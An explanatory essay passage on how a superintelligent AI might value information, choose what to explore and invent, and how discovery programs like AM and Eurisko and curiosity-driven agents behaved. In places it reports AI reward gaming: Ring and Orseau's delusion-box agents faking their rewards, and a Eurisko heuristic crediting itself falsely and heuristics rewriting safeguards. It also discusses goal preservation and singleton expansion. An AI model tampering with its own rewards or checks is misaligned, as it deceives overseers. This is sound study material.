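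The answer is worth more if the machine can use it more often. If it plans to build 1,000 factories, the perfect test is worth up to 32,000 units. A superintelligence with very large plans could therefore have good reason to run many experiments, even if it found none of them interesting.

### When free information does harm

In this model, free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, because the agent can always ignore it. I. J. Good, who also made the argument about the intelligence explosion, published a proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

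The proof assumes, among other things, that knowledge is valuable only for its uses, as Bostrom noted. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows how this assumption can fail. You would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but if a free plot summary told you who the villain was, you would enjoy the biography more than the novel. You do better to choose your book without seeing the summary.

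The same piece describes a case in which a reliable predictor has predicted whether you will seek information by looking out of a window. It has put $2 in a white box if it expected you not to look, or $1 in a black box if it expected you to look. Looking is free, but people who look will mostly leave with $1 and the rest mostly with $2. An AI might face this problem more often than people do, because others could predict its choices by running a copy of it.

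Inventors also face the problem that an experiment changes the world. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, imagines that you will be able to bet tomorrow that a car has more than ten gallons of petrol in it. Starting the car to check the gauge would burn some of the petrol, and the harm to your bet could outweigh the benefit of knowing. Similarly, a machine that builds a prototype might use up a scarce material or show a rival that the design works.

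### Curiosity without the feeling

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the online material for their book, that a superintelligence would seek knowledge but probably wouldn't have humanlike curiosity. They say a machine could investigate whatever it calculated to be worth investigating, without delighting in discovery. This is their reply to the argument that a superintelligence without curiosity would add it to itself, because a mind with no interest in learning would miss facts it needed. They object that this argument assumes a mind must either delight in discovery or not investigate at all.

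They also think human curiosity is a poor guide to what is worth knowing. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor threw lightning when he was angry. Students are often bored by the mathematics of how lightning really works, although it is far more useful.

Calculation seems least suited to discoveries whose use nobody could foresee. Suppose someone digs up an odd patch of dirt just to learn what it is, and finds buried treasure. They had no reason to expect treasure, so it's hard to see how calculation could have led them to dig. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a machine could learn from past cases that investigating oddities is sometimes useful for reasons that weren't obvious beforehand. It could then adopt a policy, such as always investigating strange squawking noises but digging up odd patches of dirt only when this takes little effort. For example, if one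 patch in 1,000 hides something worth 5,000 units, digging is worth 5 units on average. The machine should dig whenever the effort required is worth less than that, even though it will almost certainly find nothing in any given patch.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such a machine wouldn't want to give itself the feeling of curiosity as well, for the same reason that agents tend to preserve their goals. In their example, an AI that only wants to fill the universe with small titanium cubes doesn't change itself to want happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. They compare adding curiosity to taking a pill that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. The pill wouldn't make you better at buying groceries, and you might end up opening and closing the door without getting into the car.

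Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an AI might develop its own instincts and desires about exploring if its training rewarded random exploration early on, and that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. They suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. But if the AI values exploration for its own sake, giving it up would be a loss by its present goals, just as taking up happiness would be for the cube maker. It would have a reason to give up curiosity only if curiosity interfered with something it wanted more.

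Whether a superintelligence is curious may depend mostly on what it wants after training. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would most likely only calculate what knowledge is worth, though they aren't certain. They are more confident that it won't care about humanlike curiosity in particular. That second claim is also more convincing, because human curiosity is only one of many ways to get a mind to investigate. To show that pure calculation is likely, they would need evidence that training seldom produces a lasting taste for exploration, but engineers deliberately reward some learning systems for novelty.

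### Exploring and then stopping

People also try new things because they get bored. A machine that never gets bored still has to decide how much to explore (try options to learn about them) and how much to exploit (use the best option it has found). In the textbook example, an agent faces many levers that give different rewards and doesn't have time to pull them all. It should try some first, then pull the best one it found until time runs out.

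Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible recipe, never repeating one. Once it expected almost no benefit from further trials, it would turn all the other galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it had found. They think it would also try every technology with the slightest chance of helping before it stopped exploring.

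A small model shows when it should stop. Suppose each new recipe has a random tastiness between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the best so far is $m$. A new recipe scores ½ on average, so trying one costs $m - \tfrac12$ compared with eating the best cake again. It beats the old best with probability $1 - m$, and by $(1-m)/2$ on average when it does. If $N$ more cakes will follow, the agent should try a new recipe as long as

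$$N\,\frac{(1-m)^2}{2} > m - \frac12$$

With 10,000 cakes to eat, it should try about 100 recipes on average before settling on one. With a million, it should try about 1,000, so the share of cakes it uses for exploring falls from 1% to 0.1%. A superintelligence with a goal like this might invent more than all of humanity has and then stop inventing permanently.

The agent can stop confidently because it knows what a perfect score would be. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real superintelligence to have such a simple goal, and they assume that once the agent has learned its own taste, that taste doesn't change. Technology also differs from a list of recipes because one invention often makes others possible. Nobody could have tried laser surgery before the laser was invented. If a machine doesn't know how good the best possible technology is, it can't tell how close it has come, so it might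 keep exploring for much longer or stop too early.

### Discoveries that nobody can list

The formula for the value of information adds up the possible results of a test, but an inventor often can't name them all. Even very simple worlds can have too many possibilities to list. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, experimented with approximations to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised. AIXI considers every computable world it might be in, gives simpler worlds more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. The approximations searched a maze for a tile that dispensed rewards. With only two kinds of tile, a 6 × 6 grid has $2^{36}$ possible layouts, about 70 billion, which would have filled the computer's memory.

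Aslanides and colleagues therefore gave the agent simpler sets of hypotheses. In one version, the agent knew the layout of the maze and was unsure only where the dispenser was. Once it found the dispenser, it stayed there, because under its hypotheses there was nothing better to find. In another version, the agent had a separate estimate for each tile and could allow for any number of dispensers. It explored significantly more of the maze and sometimes had reason to leave a dispenser to look for a better one. Both versions had the same reward and differed only in the possibilities they could represent.

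A machine that calculates the value of knowledge might therefore seem incurious because it has too few hypotheses. If none of them includes an invention, the chance of finding it adds nothing to the value the machine calculates for looking. A superintelligence would have far more memory than a computer from 2017, but the extra memory would help less than one might expect, since each tile added to the maze doubles the number of layouts.

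Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the textbook calculation adds up specific answers, and suggest that a capable mind could instead reason about more general kinds of useful information, as it did with the patches of dirt. This is sensible when the machine has a record of similar searches. In a new field, it may be unclear which past searches count as similar, so the machine might only be able to estimate that the chance of a useful discovery is between one in 1,000 and one in ten.

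Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele showed in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise probabilities like these, at least on the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. Such an agent might even avoid free evidence. Such a superintelligence might do best to follow a rough rule, such as always devoting 5% of its resources to research with no particular aim. An observer would find it hard to tell this behavior from curiosity.

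### Agents that want knowledge for its own sake

An agent could also have knowledge as its final goal. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau designed an agent that needs no teacher or reward and aims only to explore its world completely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that such agents can concentrate on exploring because they have no other goal to balance it against.

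The designer still has to decide what counts as knowledge. One early version has the utility function

$$u = -\log \xi(h)$$

where $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the agent's beliefs gave to its history $h$ of actions and observations. The agent scores highly when improbable things happen. This works well in a world without chance. In a world with chance, the agent can get "hooked on noise", because a source of random signals always gives it something improbable to observe.

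Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by rewarding the agent for becoming less uncertain about which world it is in:

$$u = \text{Ent}(w_{\text{before}}) - \text{Ent}(w_{\text{after}})$$

Here $w$ is the set of probabilities that the agent gives to its hypotheses, and $\text{Ent}$ measures its uncertainty about which is true. Suppose both agents know that a coin is fair. The first gains one bit of utility from every toss and could go on tossing forever, but the second gains nothing, because no toss changes its beliefs. If the second agent thought the coin equally likely to be fair or double-headed, it would expect to gain about 0.31 bits from the first toss, and the expected gain would approach zero as the answer became clear. Orseau and colleagues showed that the second agent learns to predict the consequences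 of actions it doesn't take, and avoids actions that lead to traps it can't escape.

Aslanides and colleagues tested both kinds of agent in mazes. When the only unknown was the dispenser's position, the agents that sought improbable events stayed at the dispenser after finding it, because it paid out at random. The agent that sought information had nothing left to learn and wandered aimlessly. When there was more to discover, this agent ignored the reward and had explored over 90% of the maze by step 440.

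Knowledge-seeking agents are also less likely to deceive themselves. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. They argued that an agent seeking reward would use the box to show itself the highest reward, much as Everitt's hedonistic chess agent gave itself a perfect score. An agent seeking a goal would make the goal appear to have been reached, and one seeking correct predictions would show itself something easy to predict. An agent seeking knowledge wouldn't keep using the box, since it learns little from observations it wrote itself. It would still try to survive, because it has to keep working in order to learn.

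Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the most suitable design for a general AI. Their argument supports this only in the sense that the agent would reliably do what its designers built it to do. Such an agent would value a new vaccine only for what it could learn by developing it, and it might learn just as much by releasing the disease. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* responds to a fan of Elon Musk who said the world will be safe if Musk's company xAI builds a "maximally curious" superintelligence. The post calls this suggestion actively harmful. A very curious machine might find people interesting, but that would protect them only while they were worth studying, and the machine might still harm them in experiments.

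### Exploring everything

Too much exploration is dangerous for the explorer as well. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that come with a guarantee of eventually acting as well as possible in any computable world $\nu$:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big] = 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}$$

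$V^\pi_\nu$ is the reward the agent can expect from its own policy, given its history so far, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve from the same position. The guarantee sounds modest because an agent that falls into a pit only has to do as well as any policy could from the bottom.

Cohen and colleagues assumed that there is no way to get nearly perfect rewards forever in the real world. They proved that, under this assumption, any event will either happen or become inaccessible, which means roughly that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable chance of causing it. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent will eventually be either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can act freely in the real world normally has some way to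 destroy itself.

The proof works because the agent can never rule anything out. Suppose it jumps off a cliff nine times, survives, and never does it again. Some possible world looks exactly like the real one until the tenth jump, which then gives the agent perfect rewards forever. The agent would miss those rewards, so it wouldn't be acting as well as possible in that world, and the guarantee would fail. The same reasoning applies after ten jumps or 1,000, so the agent has to keep trying everything. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is about 0.7%, and that chance falls towards zero as it keeps jumping. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question, though he never tried it.

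The theorem covers any event, including the destruction of every copy of the agent, so making copies wouldn't save it. It also covers disasters for everyone else. As long as it remained able to, an agent like this would eventually build every invention within its reach, including any that could poison the atmosphere.

A superintelligence that calculates the value of knowledge has no reason to explore this much. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. The agent values rewards 10% less with each later step. If it tries the uncertain action at the very start, its expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is less than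 1%, and another attempt would lower the expected value to at most about 0.455. The agent therefore gives up for good, and will never find out if the action would have started giving rewards at step 200. Cohen and colleagues thought giving up was reasonable, given what happens to agents that don't.

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee for engineers who want an agent that learns safely. Whenever Mentee wants to explore, it hands control to a mentor. It does this more often when it expects to learn more, and less often over time. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, who doesn't have to be an expert but must be someone the engineers trust not to cause a disaster. Cohen and colleagues noted that a human mentor might avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions because they are too complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger. This protection also limits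 what Mentee can invent. It can build something new if its own model of the world predicts a good result, but it will never build something just to find out what happens if its mentor wouldn't have tried it.

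## How goals would decide what to invent

The machine that was choosing between two factory designs must first have had some reason to design factories instead of ships or medicines. If it maximises expected utility, that reason comes from its final goal and its beliefs about what is holding up progress towards that goal.

### From a goal to a list of projects

Suppose a paperclip factory can draw enough wire for 1,000 clips an hour, bend 400 and pack 700, so it makes 400 clips an hour. A machine whose goal is to make more clips can estimate how much each possible invention would raise output, multiply by the chance of success, and subtract the cost. Suppose also that the factory will run for another 10,000 hours and that each invention would double the speed of one stage.

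| Invention | Extra clips an hour if it works | Chance of success | Cost in clips | Expected gain in clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster bending | 300 | 50% | 400,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Faster packing | 0 | 90% | 100,000 | −100,000 |
| Faster wire drawing | 0 | 90% | 100,000 | −100,000 |

Faster bending is the most expensive project and the most likely to fail, but it is the only one worth starting. If it works, packing becomes the slowest stage. A faster packing machine would then raise output from 700 to 800 clips an hour, with an expected gain of 800,000 clips. Because each success changes the value of the other projects, the AI has to rank them again each time.

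A different goal would produce a different list for the same factory. If the machine only had to fill a standing order for 400 clips an hour with as little electricity as possible, it would look for the stage that wastes the most electricity and have no use for extra speed.

### Balancing resources

An agent can also deal with a bottleneck by moving resources to it from somewhere else. Omohundro's resource balance principle describes when it should stop moving them. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro imagined designing a human body and deciding how much room to give the heart and the lungs. If a little more room would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the designer should take some from the lungs. In the best design, a little more room would be worth the same in either organ. For an agent that divides a fixed amount of a resource into shares $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, this means

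$$\frac{\partial EU}{\partial x_1} = \frac{\partial EU}{\partial x_2} = \dots = \frac{\partial EU}{\partial x_n} = \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is how much one more unit of the resource would add to expected utility.

Suppose an AI has 100 computers. It uses $d$ of them to design inventions and $t$ to test them, and it produces $\sqrt{dt}$ working inventions a year. With 80 computers on design and 20 on testing, it produces 40 inventions a year. Another computer would add about a quarter of an invention a year in design but about one in testing, so testing is the bottleneck. The AI should move computers to testing until it has 50 on each, which would produce 50 inventions a year. Any other split would produce fewer. To produce more, the AI has to get more computers or invent a way to do more with the ones it has.

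Omohundro applied the principle to every part of a system, including its memory. An agent should remember in detail what it learned about a tiger that might kill it, keep a compressed version of less useful experiences, and forget anything that will never matter again.

The principle works when each extra unit of a resource does less good than the one before, but some projects are worth almost nothing until they are nearly finished. Suppose two such projects each produce a benefit equal to the square of the effort put into them. An agent with ten units of effort could put five into each and get 25 + 25 = 50. This split satisfies the principle, because an extra unit would be worth the same in both projects, but the agent would get 100 by putting all ten units into one. A machine with two designs for a fusion reactor might therefore do best to work on only one.

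### What human inventors respond to

Prices often show which resources are scarce. In 1932 the economist John Hicks proposed that when something used in production becomes relatively more expensive, people will invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested the idea on American patents from 1970 to 1994, which included the energy crises of the 1970s.

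Popp measured the share of all successful patent applications by Americans each year that went to each of 11 energy technologies. Using shares instead of raw numbers kept Popp from mistaking a change in patent law for a surge of interest in energy. Popp also estimated how useful the existing knowledge in each field was to inventors from how often new patents cited earlier ones.

Inventors responded quickly to higher energy prices. Popp's *Lessons From Patents* (2003) reports that solar energy patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975. Across the 11 technologies, a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raised patenting by about 3.5%, with over half the effect coming within five years. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found a similar figure, 3.4%, for environmental inventions in 18 mostly rich countries over 30 years.

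Energy prices kept rising until 1981, but patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s. Popp argued that as people made more discoveries, it became harder to improve on them. Later energy patents were less likely to be cited, which supports this. Popp's 1999 draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* also found that higher prices had little effect in fields where success was unlikely. So inventors seem to have considered how valuable an invention would be and how likely they were to succeed, like the machine in the paperclip factory.

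A superintelligence with nobody to trade with would have no market prices, but it could use $\lambda$ in the same way. If energy were limiting its progress, an extra unit of energy would be worth a lot to it, and so would an invention that saved energy.

A superintelligent AI might also switch between fields more easily than people do. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) found in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* that only about 10% of energy inventors worked on both clean and fossil fuel technologies. When natural gas prices rose by 10%, the average inventor already working on clean energy produced about 5% more clean inventions, while inventors who had worked on fossil fuel technologies contributed relatively little. An AI that could copy a skill from one program to another would have less reason to stay in its field.

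The form of a goal can affect what gets invented as much as its subject does. Before 1990, American rules made most new coal power stations install equipment that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust. Popp found that inventors made this equipment cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur dioxide, since nobody gained anything by exceeding 90%. A law passed in 1990 introduced permits that companies could trade, which made further cuts in pollution worth money. Inventors then came up with fewer inventions, but the new equipment removed more sulphur dioxide. Similarly, a superintelligence that only wanted to reach a fixed target would have reason to look for ways to reach it with fewer resources, but not for ways to go beyond it.

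A superintelligence without rivals might also do research that companies neglect. Popp estimated that the median energy patent saved industry $14.5 million in the long run, while the industries spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent. Companies invest too little in such research because others can use the results without paying for them. A machine that controlled everything would lose nothing to imitators, so when choosing what to research, it could count all the savings that helped its goal.

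### Which uncertain project to try first

An inventor may have several uncertain ways to do the same job and have to decide which to try first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best order under certain assumptions. In his model, Pandora has several closed boxes and knows the odds for the prize in each. She pays to open a box and see its prize, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

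Weitzman gave each box a reservation value $z$, which depends only on that box. If it costs $c$ to open and contains an uncertain payoff $v$, then $z$ is the number that satisfies

$$c = E[\max(v - z,\, 0)]$$

If Pandora already had a prize worth exactly $z$, she would be indifferent between stopping and opening this one box. Weitzman proved that she should keep opening the closed box with the highest $z$ until her best prize is worth more than the $z$ of every box still closed.

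Suppose a machine is considering two ways to make a new alloy, each of which costs 1 to try. The long shot has a 10% chance of paying 50, and the safe project will certainly pay 7. Let $z$ be the payoff the machine would need to have already for trying a project to be just worth the cost. For the long shot, 1 = 0.1 × (50 − $z$), so $z$ is 40. For the safe project, 1 = 7 − $z$, so $z$ is 6. The machine should start with the long shot because its $z$ is higher, even though its expected gain on its own is 4 and the safe project's is 6.

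$$\text{long shot first: } -1 + 0.1\times 50 + 0.9\times(7-1) = 9.4$$

$$\text{safe project first: } -1 - 1 + 0.1\times 50 + 0.9\times 7 = 9.3$$

In both cases the machine ends up with 50 a tenth of the time and 7 otherwise. But if it starts with the long shot, it has a 10% chance of never needing to do the safe project. If it starts with the safe project, it will still want to try the long shot afterwards, so it always does both.

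In Weitzman's own example, a research department can develop one technology for 15 that will save either 55 or 100, with equal probability, and another for 20 that has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The department should start with the second, because its reservation value is 140 and the first's is 70. These values come from *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023), which leaves out the interest that Weitzman included. Starting with the second technology gives an expected gain of 78, compared with 75 for the reverse order. The first technology is cheaper, has a higher expected payoff and can't fail completely, and Weitzman thought most economists or engineers might guess that it should come first.

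A department that can develop only one of two technologies should choose the safer one, and the same is true of a choice between two alloys. A superintelligence with plenty of time would therefore have reason to try long shots early, while one with a close deadline might never try them.

This rule doesn't depend on how poor the bad results are, because Pandora can ignore any prize she doesn't want. Dangerous research is different because an accident could end the search and destroy all the rewards. Weitzman pointed out that his model can include the chance of such an accident. If the long shot had a 10% chance of causing one, its reservation value would fall from 40 to about 18. It should still come first unless that chance were above about 33%.

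Weitzman also considered a machine that digs up gold and may break down permanently after each mine. It should start with the mine that has the most gold relative to the risk of a breakdown. For example, it should dig up 30 kilograms at a 1% risk before 100 kilograms at a 10% risk. A superintelligence that wanted several inventions, some of which might destroy it, would have a similar reason to leave the most dangerous ones for later.

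### Where invention breaks the rule

Weitzman assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, but in research, one project often affects the prospects of another. Suppose a new battery would cost 10 to develop and would pay 100 if a certain chemical theory is true, which the machine thinks is 20% likely. Developing the battery immediately has an expected gain of 10. Testing the theory first, at a cost of 1, would raise the expected gain to 17, because the machine would develop the battery only if the theory is true. But the test has no payoff of its own, so Weitzman's formula gives it a reservation value of −1. A machine that followed the rule would never run the test, and would neglect basic science for the same reason.

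Weitzman thought it was probably better to start with projects that reveal something about other projects, but he found it hard to turn this into a simple rule. He also assumed that the agent tries one project at a time and finishes each one it starts. Despite these limitations, he thought something like his rule should remain part of any good research strategy.

Economists and computer scientists have since relaxed some of the assumptions. According to Beyhaghi and Cai's survey, a version of the rule still works if a project has several stages and the agent can give up after any of them. The agent recalculates the project's reservation value after each stage. Another version works if each project requires one particular earlier project. But if a project can have several alternative prerequisites, even finding a plan that is sure to achieve a small fixed share of the best possible result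 is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

An invention often depends on something that can be made in several ways, such as the material for a new engine. A superintelligence would probably have to use approximations to choose among the options, so two superintelligences with the same goal and the same information might choose different projects.

Pandora also knows how many boxes there are, but an inventor can't list ideas nobody has had yet. A machine could treat the search for new ideas as one more box, though it could only guess at the odds.

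### Inventions that suit almost any goal

We may be able to predict some of a superintelligence's inventions without knowing its goal. Every plan uses space, time, matter and energy, so an invention that supplies or saves one of them could be useful for many goals. Omohundro expected a system that can change its own software to start by improving its algorithms, compilers (programs that translate code into processor instructions) and data compression. For example, it might keep data compressed in a computer's large, slow memory and unpack it in the small, fast one. He thought this would be too complicated for human programmers to bother with.

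If the system could also change its hardware, Omohundro expected it to want parts built with every atom in its intended place and to compute with as little energy as possible. A reversible computation, one that can be run backwards to recover its starting point, can in principle avoid producing heat. He predicted that the system would build fusion reactors and explore space to get more energy and matter. He joked that someone might build a chess machine and find that "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship". Self-Aware Systems' *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2014), slides from Omohundro's company, adds solar energy and better sensors.

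Bostrom made similar predictions about a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. He thought it would probably develop molecular nanotechnology, or a better way of making things, and von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. The probes are attractive because the singleton only has to build the first one, which can then build others from the material it finds. Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use resources gathered by the probes to build defences for the planet, or computers to work out how best to use the planet's own resources.

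These predictions are more convincing about what the inventions would do than about how they would work. Almost any ambitious plan needs energy, but the machine's choice of fusion, sunlight or another source would depend on what it learned about each. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might use undiscovered physical phenomena. In his earlier paper, he expected it to develop many technologies that we can't yet imagine.

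An invention can also be useful for almost any goal and still be a low priority for a particular machine. Probes to other stars can't help with anything due in the next four years, because even the nearest of them is more than four light-years away. A machine with plenty of electricity but too little data would gain more from a better sensor than from a fusion reactor.

### Technologies it might leave alone

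Rivals give a machine reasons to invent things that would otherwise be useless. Omohundro's example is "energy encryption", in which a weak system scrambles its stored energy into a form that can't be used without its key. If a stronger system attacked, the weak one could destroy the key, so the stronger system would have nothing to gain by attacking and might prefer to trade. A singleton, which has no serious rivals, wouldn't need this protection. Bostrom listed five reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped.

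A superintelligent AI might choose not to invent a technology because it foresees no use for it or expects the drawbacks to outweigh the benefits. A small difference in how much the AI cares about the future can decide whether a project is worthwhile. Suppose a probe would return 1,000 times the resources it requires, but only after 200 years. If the AI values a benefit 5% less for each year of delay, the return is worth less than 4% of those resources, so it shouldn't launch the probe. If it values the benefit only 1% less for each year, the return is worth about 134 times those resources.

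Bostrom pointed out that a machine that discounts the future would not necessarily stop expanding eventually. Judged from today, a probe launched in 100 million years would bring almost no benefit, but the resources it used would also count for almost nothing, because the machine discounts both. If the benefits would justify using those resources at the time of launch, they also justify it when judged from today.

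A final goal could also rule out a technology directly. For example, a machine that wanted people to make their own scientific discoveries would have a reason not to build an automatic scientist, even one that worked well.

Bostrom compared a singleton worried about its own stability to a world government that avoids technologies, even useful ones, that would make rebellion easier. It might also avoid developing cheap ways to make weapons of mass destruction, which would be disastrous if the government ever collapsed. A superintelligence that relied on many copies of itself might avoid an invention that would let one copy defeat the rest.

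Finally, the machine might have made a binding commitment not to develop the technology. A machine with no rivals has little need to make promises, but it might have made this one earlier, when others could still have stopped it. Bostrom supposed that the commitment would still bind the machine after keeping it became inconvenient.

People can have reason to oppose a technology that is good by ordinary engineering standards. Bostrom's example is the Luddites, handloom weavers who objected to mechanical looms. Suppose, for illustration, that one worker with a mechanical loom can make as much cloth as ten weavers. Someone who wants cheap cloth will welcome the tenfold improvement, but nine of the weavers will lose their income. They can all agree about how the loom works and how much cloth it makes. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could fully understand a malaria vaccine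 and value it only for the paperclips that the people it saved would help to make. If the factory needed no workers, the AI would value a slightly better wire bender more than the vaccine.

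## Experiments with machines built to explore and discover

The paperclip maker can work out what a better wire bender is worth by counting the extra clips. Programmers who build machines to make discoveries seldom have such a measure for an untried idea, so they have to give the machine some other rule for deciding which ideas look promising.

### AM and Eurisko

In 1976 the computer scientist Doug Lenat introduced AM, a program that looked for new mathematical concepts without a particular theorem to prove. As Lenat and Brown explained in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, it relied on a large body of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some steered it towards fruitful topics and experiments, and others rated its discoveries for usefulness and "interestingness".

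*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) reconstructs how AM got from set theory to prime numbers. Lenat had given AM a definition of when two lists are equal, and AM loosened it to define when two lists are the same size. One heuristic then searched for a standard form that all lists of the same size could share. AM produced one by replacing every item with the letter T, so three Ts could stand for any list of three things. Lenat named these lists "Numbers", and AM went on to define addition and multiplication for them.

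Another heuristic made AM define a new concept whenever some, but not all, examples of one concept were also examples of another. AM found that some numbers' sets of factors were also pairs, such as 1 and 7 for the number 7. Numbers with this property are the primes. AM then added only primes together, found that the results included the even numbers, and generated the conjecture that every even number is a sum of primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

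AM eventually stopped producing good ideas. Haase pointed out that the heuristic behind "Numbers" worked only once, because it couldn't find any further structure in the lists of Ts it had made. In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed this to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it had opened up. He also concluded that AM had benefited from its programming language, LISP. AM made new concepts by changing small pieces of LISP code, and because LISP is closely related to mathematics, a small change to a useful concept often produced another useful one.

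Lenat designed Eurisko to discover heuristics as well as concepts. Each of its concepts had a numerical "worth", such as 650 for the union of two sets. Eurisko chose a topic, then a task within that topic, then heuristics to apply to the task. Before starting the task with the highest rating, it checked whether the reasons for doing the task still held. If the task's rating fell below the next task's, Eurisko put it back and checked the next one. Lenat made Eurisko stay with one topic for minutes or occasionally days, because a program that gave up whenever progress slowed would make only superficial discoveries.

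When Eurisko changed a heuristic's LISP code, the result was almost always useless or worse. Lenat got better results by splitting each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, so that a change to one part usually still made sense. Eurisko then worked in eight areas, including number theory, three-dimensional computer chips and fleets for a war game called Traveller. Its fleet won the game's national tournament in 1981. Lenat had discarded many of its bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

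Eurisko raised the worth of heuristics that contributed to valuable discoveries. One heuristic it created soon had almost the highest possible worth, although it had discovered nothing. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could also rewrite any safeguard in code they could access, so Lenat had to block their access to a small part of the program. He had hoped Eurisko would improve the code that controlled its search, but its attempts always caused bugs.

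Eurisko could revise its own rules about what was worth pursuing, but it depended heavily on its user to interpret its results and remove unproductive heuristics. Schmidhuber criticized this dependence in 1987, and Ren, Chen and colleagues repeat the criticism in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### Rewards for curiosity

Engineers can also reward a learning system for exploring and let it find out for itself where to go. The simplest curiosity reward is for prediction error:

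$$r_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is what the agent observes next and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is what it predicted. As the agent learns to predict a place, the reward there shrinks, so it gets more reward by going somewhere new.

The trouble is that random things never become predictable. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improvement in its predictions instead. In his later version, the reward is the amount of memory that the improvement saves:

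$$r_t = C(p_{t-1}, h_t) - C(p_t, h_t)$$

$h_t$ is everything the agent has observed so far, $p_{t-1}$ and $p_t$ are its models of the world before and after the latest learning, and $C$ is the number of bits it needs to store the observations using a given model. A better model reduces this number, because the agent only has to store what the model gets wrong.

The difference is easy to see with some invented prediction errors, using the fall in error as a simple measure of progress.

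| What the agent watches | Error before learning | Error after learning | Reward for remaining error | Reward for progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A machine with a regular pattern | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error would watch the noise forever, while one rewarded for learning progress would watch the machine only until it had learned the pattern. Orseau and colleagues' knowledge-seeking agent ignores a fair coin for much the same reason.

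In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues tried a different solution, an agent that predicted a summary of the next image instead of the image itself. They trained the summary to keep only information that helped work out which action the agent had just taken. Leaves blowing in the wind don't help with this, so the summary could omit them. Without any reward from the game, the agent learned to get through about 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. In a maze, an agent that also got a reward for reaching the goal still learned to find it when random noise filled 40% of its view.

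The next year Yuri Burda, Pathak and colleagues tested agents in 54 games and simulated environments with no reward except curiosity. The agents often scored well even though the score wasn't part of their reward. Dying usually sends a player back to the start of the game, which the agent can already predict, so curiosity alone gave it a reason to stay alive. Game designers also tend to put new things along the route they want players to take, which makes games an unusually easy test for curious agents.

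Burda and colleagues then put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel to a random image. Ignoring whatever the agent couldn't affect no longer helped, because the agent's own action changed the picture. Many agents stayed at the television changing channels, and learning slowed drastically, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

In another 2018 experiment, Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for failing to predict how a fixed, randomly generated neural network would respond to the current image. The network always gives the same response to the same image, so chance no longer makes the answer unpredictable. The agent beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge using this reward and the game's own score. The game had been very hard for earlier systems because its rewards are far apart. The agent kept returning to dangerous objects, for example jumping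 back and forth over a moving skull. It may have had few chances to learn to predict the network's response to such moments, since most of its earlier attempts would have ended quickly.

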